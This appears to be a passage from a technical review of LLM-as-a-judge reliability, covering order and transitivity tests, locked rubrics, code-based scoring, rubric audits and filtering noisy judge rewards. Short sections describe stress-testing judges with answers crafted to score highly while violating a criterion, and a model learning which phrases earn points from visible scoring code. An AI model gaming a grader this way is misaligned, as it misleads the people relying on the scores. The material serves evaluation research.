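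An organisation could fix the wording of its axioms and have every team use the same text. Differences between teams' instructions may then matter less, which would help even if the judge remained sensitive to the axioms' wording. But the verdicts would still depend on which of several equivalent texts the organisation chose. That choice mattered for some judges when Weng and colleagues moved a policy's exceptions to the front.

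Keeping the text fixed also works better if the judge doesn't have to reinterpret all of it each time. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compared methods that rely directly on the raw rubric with one that first converts it into a locked scoring specification and then adjusts the scores outside the model. The raw-rubric methods tended to change their scores more when the rubric was reordered or paraphrased. The difference was smaller for short, simple rubrics, which left less to interpret.

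## Logical axioms as tests and constraints

Researchers can also use axioms without putting them in the prompt. They collect a judge's verdicts and check whether any contradict each other, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. If a judge picks answer A when it comes first but answer B when the order is swapped, at least one of those verdicts is wrong, whichever answer is better.

Most of this research uses three axioms. Order symmetry means that swapping two answers doesn't change the winner. Transitivity means that preferences aren't circular. Score–comparison agreement means that the answer with the higher score wins a direct comparison, so a judge that gives A a 4 and B a 3 shouldn't then pick B.

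Contradictions show the minimum number of errors a judge has made. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one verdict is wrong. Reversing any one of them produces a consistent ranking, so there may be only one error, but there could be two. A judge with no contradictions could still be wrong in every verdict.

### Order symmetry

Swapping the order of two answers now changes few verdicts from the best language-model judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) showed 439 pairs of answers to seven judges in both orders and subtracted the changes that occurred when they repeated the same prompt. The swap changed 37% of verdicts for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21% for the older GPT-4o, and at most 6% for each of the five judges from 2026.

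The same researchers tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. All eight had a position bias, affecting up to 24% of verdicts, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore the order. Two are retrained versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which had little position bias when used as an ordinary judge. Lukassen and colleagues can't tell whether the retraining, the form of the request or the lack of a written explanation increased the bias.

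Ordinary judges can still do badly on other material. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner. Swapping the order changed the verdict on between 24% of pairs (for GPT-OSS-120B) and 53% (for DeepSeek-V3.1). These figures include verdicts that changed by chance, and the pairs may also have been closer in quality.

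Swapping two texts changes a judge's verdict much more often when the texts are close in rank. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six judges compare school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they are to understand. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap for 66% of the pairs that were closest in the teachers' ranking and 96% of the pairs that were furthest apart.

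A verdict that stays the same after the swap is somewhat more likely to be right. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), stable verdicts from four judges matched the reference label 60% to 69% of the time. For pairs where the verdict flipped, the rate was 47% to 51%, which is close to chance.

The way researchers read a verdict can also distort the measurement. Some take it from the probabilities of the first token the judge would write, which takes less compute than generating the full reply. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 pairs on which a judge didn't begin its reply with a verdict. Swapping the answers flipped 89.7% of the verdicts read from the first token, but only 47.5% of those read from the finished reply.

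A program can enforce order symmetry, whatever the judge's bias, by running both orders and averaging the probabilities. If A gets 0.8 when listed first and 0.4 when listed second, its average is 0.6 regardless of which order ran first. For the eight decision models, this doubled the number of judge calls and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

### Cycles and the documents they occur in

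Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for cycles in comparisons of summaries. They used 30 articles with eight summaries each, which gives 28 pairs and 56 sets of three (triples) per article. Four judges picked the better summary in each pair on four qualities. Depending on the judge and the quality, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, compared with 25% for a judge that picks at random. But 33% to 67% of articles had at least one cycle.

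Gupta and Kumar conclude that a low average hides severe inconsistency in a minority of articles. Their figures for coherence support this for only some judges. The last column shows how many articles would contain a cycle if the same number of cycles were spread randomly across triples.

| Judge | Triples that are cycles | Worst article | Articles with a cycle | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
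| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 3.6% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 7.1% | 47% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.2% | 14.3% | 50% | 71% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 30.4% | 50% | 90% |

Llama's cycles are distributed across articles about as expected by chance, with no more than two in any article. Mistral's cycles cluster, with as many as 17 in one article. That is about a quarter of Mistral's total, and the maximum possible with eight summaries is 20. Some clustering is inevitable because each verdict belongs to six triples, so a single mistake can create up to six cycles.

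Removing the contradictions didn't make the rankings better overall. For each model, Gupta and Kumar ranked the eight summarisation systems in the order that reversed the fewest of its verdicts, then compared this ranking with the human one. Agreement was slightly higher than with a ranking by number of wins for Llama, slightly lower for GPT-4o-mini and the same for the other two. Mistral's ranking became perfectly consistent but remained almost unrelated to the human one, with a Kendall's tau of 0.07 both before and after the change.

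### The fewest changes to a consistent ranking

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* combines order symmetry and transitivity in one number. For each of 650 questions, a judge compared every pair of six answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. The researchers then calculated the fewest verdicts they would have to change to get a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. The easy set used answers from six models of very different ability, while the hard set used six answers all from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

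| Judge | Pairs inconsistent after a swap, easy | Fewest changes, easy | Pairs inconsistent after a swap, hard | Fewest changes, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 1.09 | 25.0% | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 2.16 | 43.6% | 6.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 3.41 | 57.3% | 8.87 |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 2.24 | 33.2% | 6.52 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the 13 judges on both sets. The paper's abstract gives a failure rate of nearly a quarter on difficult cases for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, but the full results list a rate of 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat.

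Nearly all of the changes fix order flips. Each inconsistent pair needs at least one change, and on the hard set Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 25% of 15 pairs, or 3.75. That leaves only about 0.33 of its 4.08 changes for contradictions between different pairs. The remainder is 0.16 for GPT-5-Chat and 0.27 for Llama. For these judges, the combined measure therefore adds little to a simple swap test.

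The researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different annotators, so the human figures mainly measure disagreement between people and don't show how consistent any one person is.

Judges may contradict themselves because they apply different standards to different pairs of answers. When a judge wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every pair, order flips fell by 16% and the number of changes needed by 11%. This suggests that shifting standards explain some of the inconsistency but not most of it.

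Across 13 judges, those with fewer contradictions also made fewer errors on a benchmark with known answers (rank correlation about 0.88). The judges range from small models to leading ones, so general ability could explain much of this relationship. Brocai and Becker found a weaker correlation, 0.56, between order consistency and how well a judge reproduced human rankings. With only 12 results (six judges on two collections of texts), they couldn't rule out chance. The correlation rose to 0.90 when they counted only the pairs that people had ranked far apart. Contradictions on these easy pairs appear much more informative for choosing a judge than the overall total.

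### When a violation may be reasonable

Brocai and Becker found almost no true cycles. Their judges' violations were mostly of the form "A ties with B, B ties with C, but A beats C", where a tie meant the verdict flipped when the two were swapped. This pattern made up 4% to 29% of triples.

A sensible judge could produce ties that aren't transitive. Suppose three essays have true qualities of 3.8, 3.4 and 3.0, and the judge can't detect a difference smaller than 0.5. It will rate neighbouring essays as equal but still prefer the best essay to the worst. Requiring ties to be transitive would count this as an error, although the judge has only missed small differences. Missing small differences doesn't explain a strict preference cycle if the verdicts are supposed to come from a single ranking.

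### TrustJudge

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures two kinds of inconsistency and tries to reduce both. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs on which a judge's scores and its direct comparison disagree. The non-transitivity ratio is the share of sets of four or five answers that contain at least one violation of transitivity, including those caused by ties. A set of five contains ten triples, so this ratio is much higher than one computed over single triples would be.

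The conflict ratio counts a pair as a conflict if both answers get the same score but one wins the comparison. That isn't necessarily a contradiction, since a teacher who gives two essays a B may still prefer one of them. Much of the conflict comes from rounding quality to one of five whole numbers.

Like G-EVAL, TrustJudge recovers some of the lost detail by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 62% chance of scoring 3 and a 38% chance of scoring 4, and another a 62% chance of 3 and a 38% chance of 2. Both would normally receive a 3, but their average scores are 3.38 and 2.62. TrustJudge also has the judge score answers out of 100, then converts the result to the original scale.

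For comparisons, TrustJudge adds each candidate's probabilities from the two presentation orders, while the usual method records a tie whenever the winner changes between orders. If A gets 0.60 and B 0.30 in one order, and A gets 0.35 and B 0.55 in the other, the usual method records a tie, but TrustJudge picks A because its total is 0.95 and B's is 0.85.

The table shows the results before and after these changes. The last column gives the share of comparisons that exactly matched human-checked verdicts.

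| Judge | Conflict ratio (%) | Sets of five with a violation (%) | Correct comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65 → 29.15 | 54.69 → 17.76 | 72.06 → 78.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73 → 23.75 | 37.03 → 8.46 | 75.67 → 81.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32 → 14.89 | 15.22 → 4.40 | 80.42 → 81.61 |
| GPT-4o | 27.95 → 22.60 | 24.33 → 6.01 | 78.67 → 81.51 |

Most of the fall in the conflict ratio comes from averaging the scores. With G-EVAL's method, Llama 3.1 70B had a conflict ratio of 15.77%, less than one percentage point above TrustJudge's.

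Violations of transitivity fell by more than two thirds for every judge, while accuracy rose by only 1 to 7 points. Wang and colleagues found that most violations involved ties, and their method breaks most ties. Breaking a tie can remove a contradiction without picking the better answer. It also tends to raise measured accuracy, because a tie counts as wrong when the human-checked verdict has a winner, while picking a winner at random would be right half the time.

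A judge can do well on one axiom and badly on another. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fewest order flips on the hard set, but its scores and comparisons agreed on only 33% of pairs. Llama 3.1 8B flipped more than twice as often but had a higher agreement rate, 40%. GPT-5-Chat had the highest agreement rate, 42%, down from 78% on the easy set.

### From axioms to penalties

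Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using representation theorems from decision theory to choose which contradictions to count, a choice that can otherwise seem arbitrary. A representation theorem shows that behaviour satisfies certain axioms exactly when some objective explains it. For example, if a judge compares every pair of answers, its verdicts are transitive exactly when each answer can be given a number so that the answer with the higher number always wins.

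The phrase "exactly when" means the test is complete, so if a set of verdicts satisfies all the axioms, no further check of those verdicts can uncover the same kind of irrationality. If the verdicts fail, researchers can measure how far the verdicts are from passing and use that distance as a penalty to compare or train models. Andrews describes penalties based on three theorems.

By **De Finetti's theorem**, probabilities are coherent exactly when no set of bets at the matching odds guarantees a profit against whoever holds them. Suppose a judge gives 0.7 to "the answer meets the criterion" and 0.5 to "the answer does not meet the criterion". Exactly one statement is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. If the judge had to bet at those odds, someone could sell it a ticket on each statement, for 70p and 50p, that pays £1 if the statement is true. The seller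 would collect £1.20, pay out £1, and keep 20p.

The nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4, which takes 0.1 off each number. The squared distance gives a penalty of

(0.7 − 0.6)² + (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.02.

Andrews instead uses the guaranteed profit per pound of total stake. The two tickets have a total stake of £2 and yield 20p, so this penalty is 0.10. Both penalties are zero for any coherent pair, even one that is badly wrong. For example, a judge that gives 0.99 and 0.01 incurs no penalty even if the answer plainly fails the criterion.

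**Afriat's theorem** concerns choices on a limited budget. Suppose a judge has £10 to spend on improving an answer and can buy points of accuracy and clarity. When accuracy costs £2 a point and clarity £1, the judge buys four points of accuracy and two of clarity. When the prices swap, it buys two of accuracy and four of clarity. Each time, the other combination would have cost only £8, so the two choices imply opposite preferences. Afriat proved that choices avoid such contradictions exactly when they maximise some stable measure of value. One way to penalise a contradiction is by the share by which the budgets must shrink for it to disappear, which is 20% here.

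Echenique and Saito's theorem covers beliefs and values together. Suppose the judge can buy "pass" tickets, which pay out if an answer meets a criterion, and "fail" tickets, which pay out if it doesn't. When pass tickets cost more, it buys five of them and four fail tickets. For a buyer with no taste for gambling, this makes sense only if a pass is more likely. When fail tickets cost more, it buys five of those and four pass tickets, which implies that a fail is more likely. No fixed probabilities and attitude to money can explain both purchases. Andrews's penalty is the share by which the larger payoffs must shrink to remove the contradiction, here 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

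Andrews proves properties of these penalties but doesn't test them on a model. Earlier research he cites found that GPT-3.5's choices came very close to satisfying Afriat's axiom, with average efficiency above 0.997 out of 1. Those tests offered only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so contradictions were harder to find. Andrews knows of no test of Echenique and Saito's axiom on language models.

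Choosing axioms also involves judging what counts as rational. For example, Echenique and Saito's axiom penalises a preference for known risks over unknown ones, though some people would want a cautious system to have that preference.

### Consistent rankings that contradict each other

Suppose a judge ranks a long answer A, a medium one B and a short one C. When the prompt asks for "thorough and concise" answers, the judge gives more weight to thoroughness and ranks A first, B second and C third. Changing the wording to "concise and thorough" makes it give more weight to concision and reverse the ranking.

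Each ranking satisfies all three axioms. It is transitive, its verdicts can stay the same when the order of presentation changes, and scores of 3, 2 and 1 for one ranking, or 1, 2 and 3 for the other, would match its comparisons. But the judge's verdicts on every pair are reversed between the two rankings, and a researcher who checks each prompt separately will not detect this.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) make the same point about repeated runs in *Can LLMs Rank?*. A method that shuffles the candidates at random and reports every comparison in that order never produces a cycle, but its ranking changes each run. They also had three small models rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets but never the most stable ranking. Qwen2.5 7B had the most stable ranking on all four but the most cycles on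 three. Each run sampled different pairs, so the models didn't cause all of the instability.

A test that varies the prompt can miss changes in a judge's verdicts if it records only the number of contradictions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tried several prompts on Qwen3-4B and found that its consistency scores barely changed. But a judge that ranked A over B over C under one prompt and C over B over A under another would also have identical consistency scores.

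To catch the reversal, researchers must also make invariance an axiom, requiring the same verdict on each pair under both wordings. The two rankings then contain three contradictions, and at least three of the six verdicts must change. Andrews similarly proposes describing each problem in several ways and checking all the responses together, so that violations between paraphrases "count". If a judge gives "the answer meets the criterion" a probability of 0.7 under one wording and 0.5 under another, someone could buy a ticket at 50p and sell it at 70p. Andrews's penalty is again 0.10.

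This works only if the wordings are equivalent. If "thorough and concise" is meant to put thoroughness first, the change in the judge's ranking was correct, and the penalty would push the judge towards ignoring its criteria.

Even when the wordings are equivalent, invariance doesn't determine the right ranking. The judge could remove every contradiction by ranking A over B over C under both wordings, by ranking C over B over A under both, or by declaring every pair a tie. All three have a penalty of zero, and only the criteria can determine whether a long answer should beat a short one.

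## Fixing the evaluation procedure outside the prompt

A judge usually reinterprets its criteria for every item. If a rubric requires "adequate evidence", the model has to decide what counts as adequate for each essay, and a change of wording can alter any of these decisions. An alternative is to interpret the criteria once, save the interpretation in a fixed form, and use ordinary code for every step that doesn't need a language model, such as adding up marks or applying a cap.

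Wording can still affect the results when the procedure is fixed outside the prompt. A language model usually converts the original criteria into the fixed form, and a differently worded rubric could lead to a different conversion. The judge also still has to read each item and answer the questions that code can't.

### RULERS, stage by stage

RULERS, the system behind the locked specification in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, first has a language model turn a rubric into a checklist. The original rubric for ASAP 2.0, a collection of student essays scored from 1 to 6, has one overall description for each score. The model split the rubric into four qualities (position, evidence, organisation and language) and wrote 20 checklist items, such as "States a clear position responding to the prompt".

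Each item also specifies the evidence the judge must cite. This may be a quoted sentence, a passage from a paragraph or, for something like overall flow, a short comment with supporting quotations. If no passage could settle an item, the judge lowers its confidence or flags the essay for human review.

Software then stores the checklist with a hash, a short code computed from its text. Changing one character almost certainly changes the hash, so anyone can confirm that the judge used the same checklist for every essay.

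In the second stage, the judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). The researchers give the example of an essay urging people to join the Seagoing Cowboys, who crossed the oceans to help others after the Second World War. The table shows some of the judge's marks.

| Checklist item | Mark | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Clear position | 2 | "I think that you should defineatly join the Saegoing Cowboys" |
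| Relevant evidence from the source | 2 | "It made me more aware of people of other countries and their needs" |
| Explains how the evidence supports the position | 1 | A passage from the third paragraph |
| Focused overall flow | 1 | A comment that the progression is formulaic, with two quotations |
| Grammar, spelling and punctuation | 1 | "oppurtunity of a lifetime" |

Code checks that each quotation appears word for word, misspellings included, in the sentence the judge cited. This would catch invented evidence, as when Deng and colleagues' judge praised an explanation that appeared only in the reference answer. The code doesn't check whether a quotation supports the mark, so it would accept "oppurtunity of a lifetime" as evidence of perfect spelling.

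Code also turns the marks into a score for each quality. If five items receive 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the total is 6 out of 10, which becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 on the six-point scale. The Seagoing Cowboys essay scored 4 for position, 4 for evidence, 3 for organisation and 3 for language.

These scores average 3.5, but a judge may be stricter or more lenient than people. The third stage corrects for this with 200 essays that people have already scored. A regression learns how to combine the four scores with the essay's length and the judge's confidence. A further adjustment gives the results the same distribution as the human scores, so if people gave a tenth of the 200 essays a 5 or 6, about a tenth of the results become 5 or 6. The formula stays fixed for all new essays. It gave this essay a 4, which matched the human score.

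### How much locking contributes

RULERS measures agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The table shows the results with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In the "calibrated" column, the judge gave one overall score, which was then adjusted using the same 200 human-scored examples.

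| Collection | Direct score | Direct score, calibrated | RULERS | RULERS without locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (student essays) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 | 0.677 |
| DREsS (essays by learners of English) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 | 0.506 |
| SummHF (summaries) | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 | 0.341 |
| WebNLG (text written from data) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 | 0.548 |

RULERS beats the calibrated direct score by 0.167 on ASAP 2.0, but locking accounts for only 0.031 of that. This contribution is uncertain because the score without locking has a standard error of 0.045. Locking probably helps a little, since removing it lowers the score on all four collections, but none of these falls is as large as 1.5 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent.

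Some of RULERS's advantage on essays may come from using essay length in its calibration. The calibration for direct scoring uses only the judge's overall score. If human raters tend to favour longer essays, the RULERS formula can give those essays higher scores too, even though length isn't one of the checklist's four qualities. The researchers didn't test RULERS without essay length.

The researchers also tried GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models as judges. RULERS had higher agreement than four simpler, uncalibrated methods in 14 of the 16 combinations of judge and collection. Both exceptions were on SummHF with Llama judges, where a checklist method called CheckEval did better (0.259 against 0.206 with the smaller model and 0.461 against 0.445 with the larger one). When the researchers calibrated the simpler methods too, RULERS led CheckEval by 0.009 on SummHF with GPT-4o mini. With 100 human-scored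 examples instead of 200, RULERS fell behind both CheckEval and direct scoring.

All four judges date from 2024. Current models may need less help to apply a rubric consistently, so these gains may not carry over.

### One frozen interpretation among several

Locking applies the same checklist to every essay, but it doesn't show that the checklist is right. If "adequate evidence" is vague in the rubric, the checklist may stay vague, as RULERS acknowledges, or it may define the term in a way the rubric's author would reject. Locking then turns a varying error into a constant one, which is harder to notice because the scores look consistent.

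The same rubric can also lead to different checklists. The researchers had GPT-4o convert each rubric three times. Every checklist had 20 items, as the prompt required, and the model added almost nothing that the rubric didn't support. But the checklists differed in the kinds of evidence they required. The averages and standard deviations for SummHF imply that one checklist required a quoted sentence for all 20 items, while the other two required one for only 7 and 8. The researchers compared the structure of these checklists but not the scores a judge would give with each.

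The evidence that RULERS withstands reordered and paraphrased rubrics is that its average agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable, but the scores of individual essays could still have changed.

Calibration may also explain part of the stability. If a reworded rubric produces a checklist that is one point harsher, refitting the formula to human scores will remove the difference. This benefit comes from the human scores, not from locking.

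A stricter test would convert several equivalent rubrics into checklists, mark the same essays with each checklist and compare the scores essay by essay. It would also convert the unchanged rubric several times and subtract the disagreement among the scores from those checklists. The remainder would be the disagreement that rewording causes in the whole procedure, including the conversion.

### Leaving the combination of verdicts to code

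Many rubrics contain rules about how criteria combine. For example, an unsafe answer might score at most 2 out of 5, however accurate it is. If this rule is in the prompt, the judge has to apply it at the right point. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) moves such rules into code. A language model converts the rubric into a graph before seeing any answers. The judge then assesses each criterion, and code averages, caps or vetoes the results as the graph specifies.

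Suppose an answer scores 5 for accuracy and 4 for completeness but is unsafe. The correct graph averages the scores to 4.5 and then caps the result at 2. A faulty graph might cap accuracy at 2 and then average it with completeness, giving 3. An automatic validator checks each graph for loops, missing inputs and incompatible types, but it would accept both because both are well formed. Chen and colleagues use the first graph that passes, without having a person check its meaning.

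With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the graphs produced the exact reference score 0.62 to 6.75 percentage points more often than a method that scores directly from the rubric. But on the relevance of news summaries, the rank correlation fell from 0.424 to 0.386 even though exact agreement rose from 32.7% to 33.3%. The researchers didn't reword the rubrics.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides open-source software that sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call, which prevents the other criteria from influencing the verdict. Code then adds the weights of the satisfied criteria, subtracts any penalties and divides by the total positive weight. If two criteria have weights of 3 and 2, and an answer meets only the first and incurs a penalty of 2, its score is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. The software also stores each option's numerical value separately from its position in the prompt,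 so it can shuffle the options without changing their values.

Under the same procedure, agreement with the reference labels still depends heavily on which model is the judge. On 80 artificial chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60.4% of the labels, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and Llama 3.1 8B only 19.4%. Autorubric's default safeguards added 3.1, 2.7 and 0.2 points respectively compared with a bare set-up. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each set-up once, so these small gains could be partly chance.

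### Turning criteria into programs

Code can also replace the judge. In 2025, *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* proposed asking a language model to write its judging logic as a program instead of judging each answer itself. The program costs little to run, anyone can inspect it, and it always gives the same text the same score. Once the program is written, scoring involves no prompt whose wording could change the result.

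*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) tested how well such programs work. Three models each converted the criteria for three benchmarks into Python in three ways, giving nine programs per benchmark: without outside text-processing tools, with two popular libraries, and with a wider range of tools. The table shows how often each method scored the better of two answers higher. GPT-5.5 judged the answers without a rubric, while Qwen3-30B applied the written criteria.

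| Benchmark | GPT-5.5, no rubric | Qwen3-30B, written criteria | Best program | Average program | Worst program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArgQuality (arguments) | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| HelpSteer (general answers) | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The best programs did well on arguments and fairly well on general answers, but picking the best of nine after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is. The average program beat Qwen3-30B by only 0.04 on the first two benchmarks and did worse on HealthBench. Some accuracies fall below 0.50, perhaps because a tie counts as a failure. The fastest set averaged 0.009 seconds per evaluation, compared with 1.7 seconds for Qwen3-30B.

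The conversion strongly affects accuracy. All nine ArgQuality programs came from the same criteria, yet their accuracy ranged from 0.67 to 0.91. Each program always gives the same output for the same input, but converting the criteria with another model may produce a very different evaluator.

Criteria about length, format or required words are easy to turn into code. A program can also handle some conditional rules. In an example from Dhole and colleagues, if a user mentions a penicillin allergy, the program can reward alternatives and penalise an answer that recommends amoxicillin without a warning. This works because a short list of drug names covers most of the relevant cases.

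A criterion such as "appropriately recommends urgent care" is much harder to check with a program. A program that looks for the word "emergency" would accept "this is not an emergency" and miss "get to a hospital now". Even with better language processing, it would have to work out from the symptoms whether urgent care was appropriate. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) avoided this problem by choosing ten rubrics that programs can express, so its method doesn't show how to handle criteria that programs can't express.

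Visible code can be easier to exploit, because a model that learns which phrases earn points can include them without giving good advice, a risk that Dhole and colleagues acknowledge. But it also makes mistakes easier to find. One generated HealthBench function set a maximum of 20 points although its positive parts added up to 19, so even a perfect answer would get only 95%.

### Auditing the rubric

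A frozen procedure still depends on the quality of its rubric. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric as a measuring instrument and tests how a judge behaves when using it. It checks whether the criteria are clear and separate, whether the scores are reliable and predict human preferences, and whether a bad answer can earn a high score.

In the last test, a language model is given a criterion and writes an answer meant to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. For example, a fluent customer-service reply might state a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30 days. The attack succeeds if the judge gives the answer at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model confirms the violation.

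The table shows part of the audit for rubrics from four sources, three of which are earlier methods for generating rubrics automatically. The last two rows show results for repaired versions of PReMISE's rubric.

| Rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Winner changes on rerun | Score correlation after paraphrasing | Successful attacks | Matches human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 28.1% | 0.70 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
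| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 37.8% | 0.54 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 13.9% | 0.37 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, original | 0.53 | 26.3% | 0.60 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, repaired against attacks | 0.52 | 27.4% | 0.61 | 36.0% | 64.9% |
| PReMISE, repaired for preferences | 0.50 | 24.1% | 0.55 | 43.2% | 68.6% |

No rubric is best on every measure. Judges agreed with one another almost as often with Inverse CAI as with AgentEval, but attacks on Inverse CAI succeeded much more often, so several judges can evidently share a misreading.

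Auto-Rubric shows that results can be stable on reruns without being stable under rewording. It had the fewest changes of winner when the judge ran again but the lowest correlation between scores before and after a paraphrase. The low correlation may be because its criteria are narrow. On the one dataset where the researchers measured this, only 3% of the criteria applied to a typical prompt, which would leave little variation in the scores to correlate.

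Roy and colleagues repaired their rubric in two ways. To make it more resistant to attacks, they had a model edit the criteria, for example by capping the score when an answer invents facts. They accepted an edit only if it made attacks less successful without an unacceptable loss of agreement between judges. To make the rubric match human preferences better, they kept only criteria on which the human-preferred answer usually scored higher. Each repair improved what it targeted, but in a different version of the rubric. The preference repair also slightly lowered agreement between judges and stability under paraphrasing.

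Other language models carried out the attacks and checks, and they make mistakes too. Human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the violations the checking model reported. A rubric can also make a weaker judge less accurate, as when Qwen3-32B predicted human preferences less accurately with the preference-repaired rubric than with no rubric.

### When verdicts become training rewards

Reliable verdicts matter even more when they are used to train a model, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. Rao and Callison-Burch used Autorubric scores to train Qwen3-4B to follow complex instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose by 0.039, from 0.756 to 0.795. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new responses from the same two models, the gain was only 0.023, which could have been due to chance.

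The smaller gain might mean the model had partly learned what Gemini in particular scores highly, but this experiment can't show that, because both the judge and the responses changed. The researchers call the second result inconclusive. The original gain is probably overstated, since they picked the best of ten training checkpoints using the same 81 prompts they used to measure it. They also caution that "consistency cannot establish construct validity", meaning a consistent score may still measure the wrong thing.

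Another approach is to discard unreliable verdicts before training. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to assess 16 responses to each prompt five times on every criterion. A criterion is useful for training if it consistently separates good responses from bad ones. If its verdicts differ as much between reruns as between responses, the model would mostly learn from noise.

Let q be the probability that the judge says a given response meets the criterion. Averaged over K runs, the verdicts vary between responses by

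Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]/K,

where Var(q) reflects stable differences between responses and the other term is the judge's remaining noise. Suppose q is 0.2 for half the responses and 0.8 for the other half. With five runs, the stable part is 0.09 and the noise is 0.16/5 = 0.032, so stable differences make up 74% of the total. If q is instead 0.4 and 0.6, the two parts are 0.01 and 0.048, and the stable share is only 17%.

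RAR² estimates the probability that the stable share is at least half and normally drops the criterion if this probability is below 0.55. It keeps criteria with very large weights regardless, so that noise alone can't remove an important safety requirement.

On HealthBench, verdicts on more than 40% of criteria were unstable during training. Filtering out unstable criteria raised the final score of Qwen3-4B from 46.2 to 49.7, and of a larger Qwen3 model from 69.7 to 74.3. Removing a similar number of criteria at random lowered the smaller model's score to 43.1, so the gain didn't come simply from having fewer criteria. A stricter threshold of 0.70 also lowered the score, to 44.6, because it removed useful criteria along with the noisy ones.

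GPT-OSS-120B provided both the training rewards and these final scores, which could have exaggerated the gains. More convincing evidence comes from a blind comparison in which human experts preferred the filtered model's answer in 72 of 100 HealthBench pairs and the unfiltered model's in 9, with 19 ties. On PRBench, a set of legal and financial tasks, they preferred the filtered model's answers by 79 to 18.

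On PRBench, Yin and colleagues report that filtering raised GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with experts from 72% to 96% and cut pass/fail errors from 27.8% of verdicts to 1.8%. This improvement also looks too large for filtering alone, because the filter dropped only about 15% of verdicts. Even if every dropped verdict had been an error, about 13% of the original verdicts would still have been wrong, so the judge's verdicts or the experts' labels must also have changed between the two measurements. The experts' instructions did differ, since they could choose "drop" only when assessing the filtered system.

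Making a judge more repeatable can also make it less accurate. When GPT-OSS-120B always chose its most probable next token, its verdicts became more stable, but agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than with extensive reasoning. Newer judges' scores still vary between runs. When each judge graded 100 PRBench answers four times, GPT-6 Astra gave the same total score every time to 76% of them, Claude Opus 5 to 62% and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash to 40%.

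RAR² runs the same prompt five times, so it removes noisy criteria but not criteria whose verdicts depend on the prompt's wording. Using a different but equivalent wording for each run would let the same calculation catch those too, without more judge calls.

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) discards responses instead of criteria. Two judges rate each response from 1 to 5 against the whole rubric, and their combined rating gives more weight to the more confident judge. If the ratings differ by more than a set amount (1.2 points in the medical test), the response receives the average reward of the others in its group, so it has no influence on training.

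Qwen3-4B-Base, the untuned version of Qwen3-4B, scored 0.364 on HealthBench after training with this method, compared with 0.339 after training with the best single judge and 0.330 with the two judges but no disagreement rule. On science questions from GPQA Diamond, it scored 0.412, compared with 0.406 with the best single judge, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The results depended heavily on the cut-off. In a test with another pair of judges on 1,000 HealthBench questions, training without the rule gave a score of 0.314. A cut-off of 1.2 points raised it to 0.330, but cut-offs of 1.0 and 1.4 lowered it to 0.301 and 0.273. This uneven pattern suggests that some of the differences came from chance variation between training runs, and that the best cut-off may not work as well elsewhere.

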